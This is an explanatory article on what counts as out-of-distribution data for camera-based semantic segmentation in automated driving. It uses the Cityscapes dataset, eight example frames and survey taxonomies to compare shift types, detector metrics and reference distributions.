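# Defining out-of-distribution data for driving cameras

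## Training data, test data and the images a driving camera may meet

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. The distinction matters for automated driving because engineers usually test a camera network on images much like its training images, and accuracy on those is a poor predictor of how the network will handle very different ones. How different an image has to be to count as OOD, and in what respect, is less clear than the term suggests.

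Researchers disagree about how a network that learned to interpret street scenes from daylight images, most of them German, should handle a foggy frame. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, count such a frame as out-of-distribution (OOD) and want a monitor to flag it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, want the network to cope with changes of weather and give warnings only for kinds of object it never learned. Both views are reasonable. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, found that the accuracy of a clear-weather network drops rapidly as fog thickens, but fog does not change what kinds of object are in the scene. Stating the disagreement exactly requires some statistics and a specific network to apply them to.

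### The network and its training images

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as road, car or person. A neural network does this using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. For each pixel, it computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and predicts the most probable class. During training, a program repeatedly compares the predictions with hand-drawn labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the differences.

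Suppose the network in the fog learned from Cityscapes, a public collection of street images. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded the images from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries, over several months in spring, summer and autumn (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists the conditions as daytime and good or medium weather. The team deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, which they thought needed separate datasets.

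Each image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An image is therefore a list of about 6.3 million numbers, which most of the literature describes as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images from 27 of the cities, at more than an hour and a half per image. (Another 20,000 images, from the other 23 cities, have rougher labels, which the example network does not use.) As is usual in machine learning, the 5,000 fall into separate sets with separate jobs:

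- The training set, 2,975 images, serves to adjust the parameters.
- The validation set, 500 images, lets developers compare versions of a network and decide when to stop training.
- The test set, 1,525 images, is for the final measurement. The organisers withhold its labels, so nobody can tune a network to them.

Held-out data are labelled data that developers keep out of training. Since outsiders cannot score a network on the Cityscapes test set themselves, many studies use the validation set instead. Cordts and colleagues divided the images by whole city, so no training city appears in the validation or test set. They also balanced the sets by city size, region and time of year.

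The annotators used 30 classes, of which 19 count in the evaluation. Eight of these cover people and vehicles: person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train. The other eleven cover the surroundings: sky, vegetation, terrain (grass, soil or sand), road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light. Everything else, including luggage, animals and movable rubbish bins, is treated as "void", and void pixels affect neither the training nor the score. The example network can only assign a pixel to one of the 19 classes and has no option for "none of these".

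The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assigned to the class, divided by the number that either assigned to it. If the annotators marked 100 pixels as car and the network marks 90, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80 / 110, or 73%. The mean IoU is the average over the classes.

### Distributions and samples

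If a camera had a single grey pixel with 256 possible brightness values, the probability distribution of its images would be a list of 256 probabilities that add up to one, with larger entries for more common brightnesses. A real camera has too many possible images to list, so statisticians describe their distribution with a density, written p(x), where x is an image. Density is probability per unit of volume, and its integral over a region of image space is the probability that an image falls in that region. The density at a point is not itself a probability and can exceed one. For example, a quantity that spreads evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that interval. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of points where the density is above zero, which here means all the images that can occur, however rarely.

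The probability of the labels y given the image x is p(y|x). For clear street images, the labels are almost certain given the image. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 30 Cityscapes images agreed on 96% of the pixels. Multiplying p(x) by p(y|x) gives p(x, y), the joint density of images and their labels from which a training set is supposed to be drawn.

Nobody has access to the full distribution of images a driving camera may meet. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) distinguish the population, which is the distribution where the system will actually drive, from the sample, which is the finite set of images that developers hold. Any figure for how well a network generalises is an estimate, based on the sample, of how it will perform on the population.

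The estimate depends on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Images are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, and independent if knowing which image was drawn doesn't help predict the next one. If both conditions hold, the average error on held-out images approaches the average error on the population as the number of held-out images grows.

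Driving data fit poorly with both parts of the assumption that images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The Cityscapes camera recorded 17 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The annotators labelled one frame from each 30-frame snippet, which reduces this dependence. But the team chose the 5,000 images by hand, for variety, so they are not a random sample of any city's traffic. Abrecht and colleagues consider even an approximately i.i.d. sample very difficult to get in so many dimensions, especially where rare events matter. Developers often make the assumption anyway and extend it to the images the system receives in operation. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the closed-world assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

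Recording conditions affect results even within Cityscapes. Cordts and colleagues trained a network on the 500 validation images and tested it on subsets of the test set. City size and region changed the score by less than 1.5 percentage points, but the network scored 3.8 points higher on images from the end of the year than on the full test set. The team guessed that the softer light of a cloudy autumn was the reason.

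### Shifts, and the conditions a system is built for

A distribution shift occurs when the images a camera captures in use come from a different distribution than the training images. Two types appear often in the driving literature.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates), p(x), changes while the distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Hodge and colleagues add hardware causes, such as a camera that starts to produce blurred images, and more rain or fog than the designers planned for.

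In a semantic shift, the world contains classes that the training labels do not include. Gao and colleagues write this as a difference between the training and test label sets. Under a covariate shift, a correct answer is still among the network's options, but under a semantic shift the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label", as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

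Both definitions, like any use of "OOD", compare one distribution with another. The reference distribution is the one we compare an image with. An image is in-distribution if it comes from the reference distribution, or if people agree to treat it as if it does; otherwise it is OOD. Keser and colleagues, for instance, use the Cityscapes training set to represent the reference distribution and treat the validation set as in-distribution.

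Automotive engineers have their own written boundary, the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as the conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, an ODD might be limited to city streets in Germany in daylight, without heavy rain or snow.

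A description of the operational design domain (ODD) does not determine the pixels in a camera's images. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the ODD from the sensor data distribution, which is the distribution of the values that a given camera records. An ageing sensor can change this distribution while the car stays on the same streets in the same weather, whereas a change in the conditions on the road generally changes the recorded values too.

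### How researchers score a detector

An OOD detector scores how unusual each input is and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more OOD images but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers mostly report two numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Perfect ranking gives 100% and random guessing gives 50%. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower is better.

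A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a detector scores 20 in-distribution and 20 OOD images from 0 to 100. Of the in-distribution images, 18 score below 30, one scores 50 and one scores 80. Of the OOD images, six score 40 and 14 score 90. There are 400 pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image, and a pair is correct if the OOD image scores higher. The 18 in-distribution images that score below 30 give 18 × 20 = 360 correct pairs, and the other two give 2 × 14 = 28 more. The AUROC is the share of pairs that are correct, which is 388 / 400, or 97%.

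For FPR@95, Keser and colleagues take in-distribution images as the positive class. The detector must then accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, so the threshold lies just above 50 and the six OOD images at 40 are wrongly accepted, giving an FPR@95 of 30%. Other papers take OOD images as the positive class. The detector must then flag at least 19 of the 20 OOD images, which lowers the threshold to 40, and two in-distribution images are wrongly flagged, giving 10%. The results differ threefold for the same detector and images because of a convention that is easy to miss in a results table.

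Real results vary about as widely. Keser and colleagues tested two artificial fogs, one denser than the other. On the denser fog, a common score that uses the segmentation network's own outputs had an AUROC of 49%, no better than chance. Their best method estimates the probability density of Cityscapes images from features extracted by a large pre-trained network. At the 95% threshold, it misclassified none of the frames in denser fog as in-distribution, but 36% of those in lighter fog. Neither metric shows whether fog should count as OOD, because someone has to sort the test images into in-distribution and OOD before either metric can be computed.

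### Eight test images

Eight frames, A to H, make the sorting concrete. All of them go to the Cityscapes network.

- **A** is an ordinary street on a dry day, in a city that does not appear in the training set.
- **B** is the same street in light artificial fog. Sakaridis and colleagues made such images by blending each pixel of a clear Cityscapes image with the colour of the fog. The share of the original light that survives is exp(−βℓ), where ℓ is the distance to the object and β sets the thickness. In their lightest version visibility is about 600 metres, and a car 50 metres away keeps 78% of its light.
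- **C** is the same street again, in dense artificial fog. At the thickest setting visibility is about 50 metres, and the same car keeps 5%. The labels carry over from the clear image unchanged, even for objects that have all but vanished from the picture.
- **D** is a daylight street in India, of the kind that *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) took from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts to test networks that had learned from Cityscapes.
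- **E** shows a crate that has fallen off a truck and lies on the carriageway. No evaluated Cityscapes class fits it.
- **F** shows a tree standing in the middle of the road. Trees belong to the class "vegetation" and are common in the training images, at the roadside.
- **G** is an ordinary street with a solid block of white where part of the camera's sensor has died.
- **H** shows a child stepping out from behind a parked car, in good light. Cityscapes has classes for both, and its finely labelled images contain on average seven people and about twelve vehicles each.

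## Deciding which meaning of out-of-distribution is intended

The simplest definition of OOD data compares the test distribution with the training distribution, which serves as the reference. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call test data OOD if the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), differs in any way between the training and test data, and in-distribution if it is the same. Most other definitions are narrower, because this one makes almost all new data OOD and applies only to whole sets of images.

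### Sets of images and single images

Requiring test data to have exactly the same distribution as the training data is very strict. The Cityscapes validation images come from cities outside the training set, so their distribution is very unlikely to be identical. Under this definition the validation set is OOD, although most researchers treat it as in-distribution by convention. Images from a second drive through the training cities a month later would probably be OOD too. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, recall earlier findings that image collections have quirks from the way people gathered and curated them. A detector that separates two collections may have learned only those quirks.

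A distribution also belongs to a source of images rather than to any one image, so a set of frames can be clearly shifted even when a typical frame in it is ordinary. Suppose that the brightness of training frames averages 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 20, and that frames from a slightly gloomier city average 95 with the same spread. A frame of brightness 95 is ordinary in either city, since it is only a quarter of a standard deviation below the training average. But the mean of 400 independent frames has a standard error of 20 / √400 = 1, so a mean of 95 is five standard errors below 100, and chance is not a believable explanation.

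Detectors have to judge one image at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states this task in its most general form, as a hypothesis test on a single image. The null hypothesis is that image x came from the reference distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from another distribution Q from a family of candidates. The detector's score, φ(x), is the test statistic, and a score below the threshold rejects the null hypothesis.

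Such a test can flag in-distribution images and miss out-of-distribution ones. If the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images, the detector flags one ordinary Cityscapes frame in 20. It also has little chance of flagging image A, the dry street in a new city, because a training city could easily have produced the same picture. The result also depends on the family of candidates, which is easy to overlook in the notation. Two researchers who agree about P will choose different scores φ and flag different images if one has fog in mind and the other has lost cargo in mind.

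In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the difference-in-distribution definition and worry that it may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four meaningful types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Based only on the ordinary meanings of these names, one might put the foggy frames B and C under transformed distributions, the Indian street D under related ones, and the crate in E under the complement, meaning whatever the known classes leave out. Artificial fog could arguably count as synthetic too. Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for authors to state which shifts their work considers.

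The same trouble exists in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that authors define "distributional shift" through several different mismatches, for example between sequences of events or between datasets. They list five components that can change, including how the world responds to an action and how the state of the world becomes an observation. In published benchmarks and in their own small experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, and no method was best throughout. None of the studies in their selection had tested a change in how observations are produced, which for a driving camera would include fog and dead pixels. The paper concludes that a claim of robustness should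 name the changes tested.

### Generalisation and detection

A system can respond usefully to an unfamiliar image in two ways. The network can label it correctly anyway, which is OOD generalisation, or a monitor can flag it as unfamiliar so that the system abstains, which is the purpose of OOD detection.

Image C, the street in dense fog, can be used to test either generalisation or detection. To test generalisation, a researcher runs the network on C and computes the mean IoU between its output and the labels carried over from the clear frame. To test detection, the researcher runs a detector on C and counts a flag as correct and a missing flag as an error. A system that segments C well but doesn't flag it does well on the first test and badly on the second. Keser and colleagues counted a foggy frame as an error if the detector accepted it, however well a segmentation network might have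 handled it.

Fog complicates the choice further because it hides distant objects more than near ones, so the two demands can apply to different parts of the same frame. At C's thickness, 55% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with about a quarter of 1% from a car at 100 metres. It is reasonable to expect the network to label the near car. The far car leaves almost no trace in the pixels, so a correct label there would be close to a guess.

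*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mostly bases its definition on the type of shift. Researchers usually expect a classifier to generalise under a covariate shift and to make no prediction under a semantic one. The survey also gives a second definition, taken from earlier work, in which OOD detection looks for samples to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Cannot" fits the crate in E, since the network has only 19 classes. "Does not want to" describes a decision that people make about the model. The survey's examples are medical image classification, privacy-sensitive uses, and game-playing systems that work in only one environment. In such cases, a developer may prefer to reject every input that deviates from the training distribution, even if its class is familiar.

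The disagreement about fog depends on whether driving belongs on that list. Yang and colleagues use driving as a leading example of OOD detection, with a car that hands over control when it meets scenes or objects it has never seen. They also call detecting covariate shifts controversial because it competes with making models generalise, and they accept such a task only if whoever proposes it has reconciled the two aims. For the Cityscapes network, the developers would have to say how thick the fog must be before they stop expecting good segmentation and want a warning instead.

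One attempt to reconcile the meanings, full-spectrum OOD detection, counts images with a covariate shift as in-distribution. A detector's score then falls if it flags B or C and rises if it flags E, which is close to what Gao and colleagues want from a driving network. Yang and colleagues report that most earlier detectors were sensitive to covariate shifts rather than semantic ones. If that is right, a detector can score well on flagging foggy images and still be poor at flagging crates.

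### Five problems with overlapping names

OOD detection is closely related to outlier detection, anomaly detection, novelty detection and open set recognition. Some authors use "OOD" for all five, as Hodge and colleagues do in their review of autonomous systems. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses the collective term proposed by Yang and colleagues, "generalized OOD detection", and excludes generalisation from its scope.

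Yang and colleagues separate the five problems by four criteria: whether the unusual inputs have a covariate or a semantic shift, whether the in-distribution data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify in-distribution inputs, and whether it learns from a training set before judging new inputs or has all the data from the start.

| Problem | Unusual inputs | In-distribution data | Must also classify them | Data available |
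|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate shift | Treated as one group | No | Training set, then new inputs |
| Semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection | New classes | One class or several | No | Training set, then new inputs |
| Open set recognition | New classes | Several classes | Yes | Training set, then new inputs |
| OOD detection | New classes | Usually several classes | Yes, with some exceptions | Training set, then new inputs |
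| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the collection | No | Everything at once |

In anomaly detection, someone must first define what is normal. In the survey's example, a detector for anything that is not a hot dog treats steak, rice and cats as anomalies but ignores the difference between French and American hot dogs. In factories, where sensory anomaly detection is common, normal means an undamaged product. Novelty detection has the same formal definition as semantic anomaly detection and differs mainly in attitude. An anomaly suggests an error or fraud, whereas people who look for novelties hope to learn from them.

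Open set recognition and OOD detection also address the same problem, according to Yang and colleagues, but researchers test them differently. In open set recognition, they usually split one dataset by class. They might train on six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and treat the other four as unknown. With Cityscapes, they could hold back buses and trains. In OOD detection, they usually take the unusual data from a second dataset. For example, they might test a classifier trained on the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 with the house numbers in SVHN. Researchers in open set recognition also discourage using extra training data, which some OOD methods rely on.

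The formulas for "new classes" cover more cases than the phrase does. Yang and colleagues write a semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels, p(y). Taken literally, that includes a city with twice as many cyclists as the training cities, even though it contains no new classes. They exclude such cases in words, by requiring that OOD samples share no labels with the training data. Tamang and colleagues instead write a semantic shift as a change in p(y|x), which would also cover a change in annotation rules, such as labeling a grass verge as vegetation instead of terrain.

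Yang and colleagues illustrate their framework with classifiers that give one label to a whole image. A segmentation network labels each pixel, so a single frame can contain both familiar and unfamiliar classes. The following classification of the eight images allows for this and defines normal as dry daytime streets like those in Cityscapes.

| Image | Sensory anomaly detection | OOD detection by new class |
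|---|---|---|
| A, new city | Normal | In-distribution |
| B, light fog | Anomaly | In-distribution |
| C, dense fog | Anomaly | In-distribution |
| D, street in India | Anomaly, if "normal" is limited to German streets | In-distribution, apart from objects outside the 19 classes |
| E, crate | Not a target | OOD where the crate is |
| F, tree in the road | Normal | In-distribution |
| G, dead part of the sensor | Anomaly | In-distribution |
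| H, child behind a car | Normal | In-distribution |

The entry for D depends on how one reads the labels, because somebody has to decide whether an auto-rickshaw is a kind of car, a kind of motorcycle or something without a class. The crate in E belongs to no labelled class, but similar objects may well appear among the void pixels of the training images.

Outlier detection has no column because whether a frame is an outlier depends on the other frames in the collection. In a folder of 1,000 foggy frames and one clear one, the clear frame would be the outlier, even if it was image A.

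Neither column picks out F or H, perhaps the two frames that would alarm a human driver most. Yang and colleagues exclude anomalies that depend on context. Driving researchers have their own taxonomies of such "corner cases".

### The framework after vision-language models

Three of the framework's four authors later helped revise it because a new kind of model, the vision-language model, had changed how people build detectors. These models learn from images paired with text and can score how well a picture matches a phrase. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which a user can turn into a classifier by typing a list of class names. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls OOD detection "zero-shot" if it uses no in-distribution images to train or run the detector.

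In this setting, an image is compared with a list of class names instead of a distribution of street images. "OOD" means semantically different from the listed classes, whatever the model saw in training. CLIP learned from a huge range of pictures, probably including plenty of crates and fog. If the list consists of the 19 Cityscapes names, the crate in E is still OOD and the foggy street in C is not.

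To see which of the five problems were still active, Miyai and colleagues listed the papers from leading conferences and journals between 2021 and April 2025 that used vision-language models. They found 26 on OOD detection and 21 on sensory anomaly detection. Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection together had three, two of which were really about general-purpose anomaly detectors. Open set recognition and outlier detection had one each.

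Miyai and colleagues conclude that open set recognition has merged into "hard" OOD detection, which now also splits one dataset into known and unknown classes. They think semantic anomaly detection has faded partly because it became too easy. With a single normal class, results on the usual datasets had already reached about 99%. With several normal classes, the common approach treats them all as one "normal" class, which makes no use of CLIP's ability to tell them apart. They describe outlier detection as inactive.

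The count covers only image research with one family of models, so it is weak evidence that a problem has disappeared elsewhere. Cleaning a driving dataset before training is still outlier detection as Yang and colleagues define it, even if people call it something else.

The revision also shows a difference between the two problems that stayed active. Miyai and colleagues argue that the definition of an anomaly does not depend on whether a model can generalise to it. A damaged product is an anomaly because it departs from a standard that people set in advance. In Image G, for example, the dead part of the sensor is a fault even if the network correctly guesses the hidden road, and a maintenance team would want to know about it. By contrast, the "cannot or does not want to" definition of OOD depends heavily on what the network can handle.

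Miyai and colleagues describe another task that grew out of OOD detection, called unsolvable problem detection, for models that give text answers to questions about images. The model should decline to answer when, for example, none of the options offered is correct. The same is true of the Cityscapes network whenever it has to label a crate, because none of its classes is correct.

### Anomalies, outliers and novelties

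An older line of work defines unusual data by probability, without using labels. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that normal behaviour follows a distribution with density p⁺(x). An anomaly is any x for which p⁺(x) is at or below a threshold τ, chosen so that this is rare for normal data. Image H could be an anomaly if children seldom step out from behind parked cars, even though both classes are familiar.

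The tree in F also fits Ruff and colleagues' definition of a contextual anomaly, an observation that is improbable given its context. For these anomalies, they replace p⁺(x) with a conditional density p⁺(x|t), where t is the context. Their example is an average daily temperature below freezing, which is normal in Antarctica but abnormal in the Amazon rainforest. Similarly, a tree is ordinary beside a road but very improbable in the middle of one. In a group anomaly, several related observations are improbable together even though each is ordinary by itself. The 400 gloomy frames in the earlier example could count as a group anomaly if they came from the same drive.

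Some authors give "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty" separate meanings, which Ruff and colleagues illustrate with cats. If the normal distribution consists of cats, a dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare cat breed, is an outlier because it is a real but improbable draw from the normal distribution. A new breed is a novelty because the distribution of cats has changed. They then drop the distinction and call all three anomalies, since the methods for finding them are essentially the same.

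These meanings differ from those in Yang and colleagues' framework. Their novelties belong to none of the training classes, so a new breed would not count if the training class was "cat". Their outliers stand out from the rest of a given collection, whereas the LaPerm is an outlier here even if no other cats are present.

The two sets of definitions also classify road images differently. By the definitions in the cat example, the dead sensor in G is an anomaly, since a hardware fault produced the white pixels. The child in H is an outlier, and an electric rental scooter, which reached German streets after the Cityscapes team had finished recording, is a novelty. In Yang and colleagues' framework, G is a sensory anomaly, H falls into no special category, and the scooter is a novelty only if it fits none of the 19 classes. Anyone who reads that a detector "finds outliers" therefore needs to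 know which definition of outlier is meant.

### A matter of degree

Ruff and colleagues' threshold τ has to be chosen, and the boundary between familiar and new classes is not much clearer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the Sorites paradox. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single removal stops it from being a heap. They argue that nobody can say exactly how different an image must be before it counts as OOD, for the same reason.

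Their evidence comes from the labels in existing tests. Some OOD labels nearly repeat an in-distribution label, such as "African bush elephant" and "African elephant". Others overlap with one, such as "corn" and "food". Others describe only part of the image, so an image labelled "athlete" may count as OOD even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, which is an in-distribution class.

Long and colleagues therefore measure the size of a shift instead of its presence. They start from CLIP's numerical description of an image and apply a transformation trained on pairs of short texts that differ only in subject or only in style. After the transformation, half of the numbers should describe the subject and the other half the style. For each half, the shift is the distance to the nearest image in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They divide a larger collection, ImageNet-21K,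 into 64 subsets by combining eight levels of semantic shift with eight of covariate shift.

They then tested detectors built on a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. For most methods, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The common score based on the classifier's highest class probability gained about 5.6 points per level. Two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat, gained only about one point per level, which suggests that they respond to something other than the picture's subject.

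Covariate shift had a smaller and less consistent effect. More covariate shift usually made detection slightly worse on the photographs of ImageNet-21K, but it made detection easier for many methods on computer-generated images in strong styles, such as paper cut-outs. Long and colleagues think the style itself looked unfamiliar enough to count as OOD. One distance-based method became as sensitive to the style as to the subject.

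A single AUROC averaged over a mixed test set hides all this, so there is a good case for measuring degrees. But the measurement relies on its own definition of "semantic", which is whatever the trained transformation puts in one half of CLIP's numbers, and the people who designed it chose the levels. A scale also doesn't remove the need for a decision. Fog shows this more clearly than animals do, since visibility can take every value between those of images B and C. No one can say at exactly how many metres of visibility a street becomes OOD relative to Cityscapes, but a car still has to keep driving or hand over control. A developer can choose a limit for practical reasons, much as a road authority chooses a speed limit.

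### What matters for the task

Ahmed and Courville would exclude fog from OOD detection. In their view, only semantic shifts should be detected, and which shifts count as semantic depends on the task. They think models should be robust to all other shifts, including camera and image-compression artefacts.

Their example is a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The scene is an anomaly if the task is to classify scenes, but not if the task is to recognise objects. In object recognition, a model that becomes less certain because of the kitchen has a bias that its developers should want to remove. The same distinction applies to image F, which shows a tree in the lane. A segmentation network should label the tree as vegetation wherever it stands, so F is not an anomaly for that task. F is highly anomalous for the part of the system that plans a path, so two teams working on the same car could disagree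 about it and both be right.

The advice to be robust to camera artefacts is harder to accept for G. Robustness makes sense for compression noise, which leaves the scene visible. But where part of the sensor has failed, the image contains no information about what lies behind the white block, so even a robust model couldn't detect a cyclist there. The argument works if the task is instead to decide whether the camera is fit to drive with, because then the white block is exactly what matters, and so is dense fog. This reading keeps the more useful half of Ahmed and Courville's claim, that OOD detection means little until someone has stated the task, but gives up the assumption that only the object's identity matters for object recognition.

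### Where the inconsistency comes from

Part of the explanation is historical. Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" back to the 19th century, whereas Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017. By then the older fields had their own vocabularies, typical uses and test data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, 2021) observes that researchers investigated these problems independently, although the problems shared many concepts. Class labels mattered to people building image classifiers but not to statisticians cleaning a table of measurements.

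Definitions in terms of distributions are hard to test because nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so researchers use pairs of datasets, which are free to download. Ahmed and Courville trace the standard practice of training a classifier on one dataset and treating others as OOD to a 2017 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. For example, classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 are tested on random noise, scenes, house numbers or TinyImageNet. Simple image statistics are enough to recognise the noise, scenes and house numbers. But TinyImageNet shares dogs, cats, frogs and birds with CIFAR-10, so a detector may lose marks for correctly accepting a photograph of a frog as familiar.

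Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class at a time from a single dataset, so that the held-out class and the remaining classes share largely the same collection quirks. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that most evaluations still used a standard set of datasets that differed from the training data in arbitrary ways. The best detectors already scored nearly perfectly on these datasets.

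When authors use a pair of datasets in place of a definition, they can leave "OOD" undefined, and their choice of score then determines what it means. Li and colleagues argue that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features measure the wrong thing, because a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes cannot be expected to recognise OOD inputs. A low score from such a detector may mean that the image is hard to classify. An author who then reports the image as "OOD" has changed the meaning of the term, probably without intending to.

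The reference data can also have unstated definitions. The RVL-CDIP dataset consists of scanned documents in categories such as letter, budget and resume, but its creators never published definitions of those categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that later researchers used receipts and business cards as OOD test data, although the "budget" category included receipts and the "resume" category included business cards. The researchers could not have known this, and their tests marked a detector wrong whenever it correctly treated a receipt as familiar. The team that reported the problem had already built a separate test set for each meaning of OOD. One contains 1,002 documents that belong to the known categories but come from a different source, and a classifier should still sort them correctly. The other contains documents outside the categories, which a classifier should reject.

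## Choosing the distribution that images are compared with

A team that has decided to look for fog, lost cargo or both must also decide what to compare images with. The Cityscapes training set is the obvious choice for the example network, but it is a collection of files and doesn't come with a probability distribution.

Tamang and colleagues describe a data distribution as the arrangement of values in a dataset, which is easy to confuse with a probability distribution. Taken literally, the arrangement of values in the Cityscapes training set gives each of its 2,975 images a probability of 1 in 2,975 and every other image a probability of zero. Any new frame would then be OOD, even one that the same camera recorded a fraction of a second after a training frame. A more useful reference has to be a larger population from which the 2,975 images are a sample, but the image files don't determine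 which population that is.

The training images result from decisions about which cities, routes, months and cameras to use, which frames to keep and how to label them. Nobody has turned these decisions into a formula for p(x). The same images can be described as representing the training cities in dry daylight or dry daytime streets in central Europe. Image A, from a city outside the training set, is OOD under the first description and in-distribution under the second.

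### Road conditions and pixel values

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish the ODD from the sensor data and the population from the sample, which gives four distributions. In the population, the ODD distribution includes how often it will rain where the cars drive. In the sample, it includes the share of rainy scenes that the developers recorded. The sensor data distribution in the population covers every array of pixel values that the camera will produce, and in the sample it covers only the recorded files. Engineers plan in terms of rain and pedestrians on future roads, but a network learns only from those files.

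Like an ageing sensor, a new camera or new software for adjusting its colours changes the recorded values even when the traffic stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues call this a domain mismatch when it makes the development data differ from the data the network processes in use. They also use the term for differences in the conditions themselves, such as a new region.

Abrecht and colleagues argue that the ODD cannot be described in enough detail to determine the pixels of an image, using a single intersection as their example. Planning a route through it requires a description of the lanes, signs, lights and traffic, while building a vision system also requires the illumination, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view. Ten properties with five possible values each already give about 9.8 million combinations, of which 2,975 images can cover at most 0.03%. The number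 of possible Cityscapes-sized images has about 15 million digits.

The ODD can therefore only be a coarse description in words. Abrecht and colleagues would use it to plan where and when to record, and leave the details to chance, so they favour recording in varied real conditions over test tracks and synthetic images, where somebody has to choose the details.

Even a good description can become outdated when the streets it describes change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which many detection datasets lack. A detector trained on such data would generally classify a scooter and its rider as a pedestrian. A scooter is inside the ODD "city streets in Germany in daylight", which describes the streets both before and after scooters arrived. But the distribution of images from those streets has changed, so a reference distribution needs to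 specify a date as well as a place.

Developers may also make the training set differ from the population on purpose. Safety engineers usually define risk as exposure times severity, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a team can account for severity by including more images of rare but dangerous situations. Suppose the team adds 500 images like H, in which a child steps out from behind a car, to the Cityscapes training set. They would make up 14% of the new set, far more than their share of real traffic. The team would probably be right to add them, but images like H would then be common in the training set and still rare on the road, so a density estimated from either one would be a poor estimate for the other.

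### Inside the ODD but outside the data

Hodge and colleagues draw these relations as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could experience. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers. M has gaps, labelled B, where the model makes errors because of its structure or training.

Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may be inside C but outside M, because the model had too little data to learn it. A sign can also fall into a gap B if the developers chose training settings for the best overall score and the model failed to learn that sign as a result. They count the rare sign and the sign in the gap as OOD relative to the model, although both are inside the ODD.

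Both signs can be in the training images, so someone who compared them with the dataset might call them in-distribution. But the reference in the diagram is what the model has learned, so two networks trained on the same files could have different gaps, and the same sign could be OOD for one and in-distribution for the other. The diagram also shows regions without probabilities, so a sign is inside C whether a car passes it daily or once in ten years. For a car that can drive anywhere, C is all of W, so nothing is outside the ODD.

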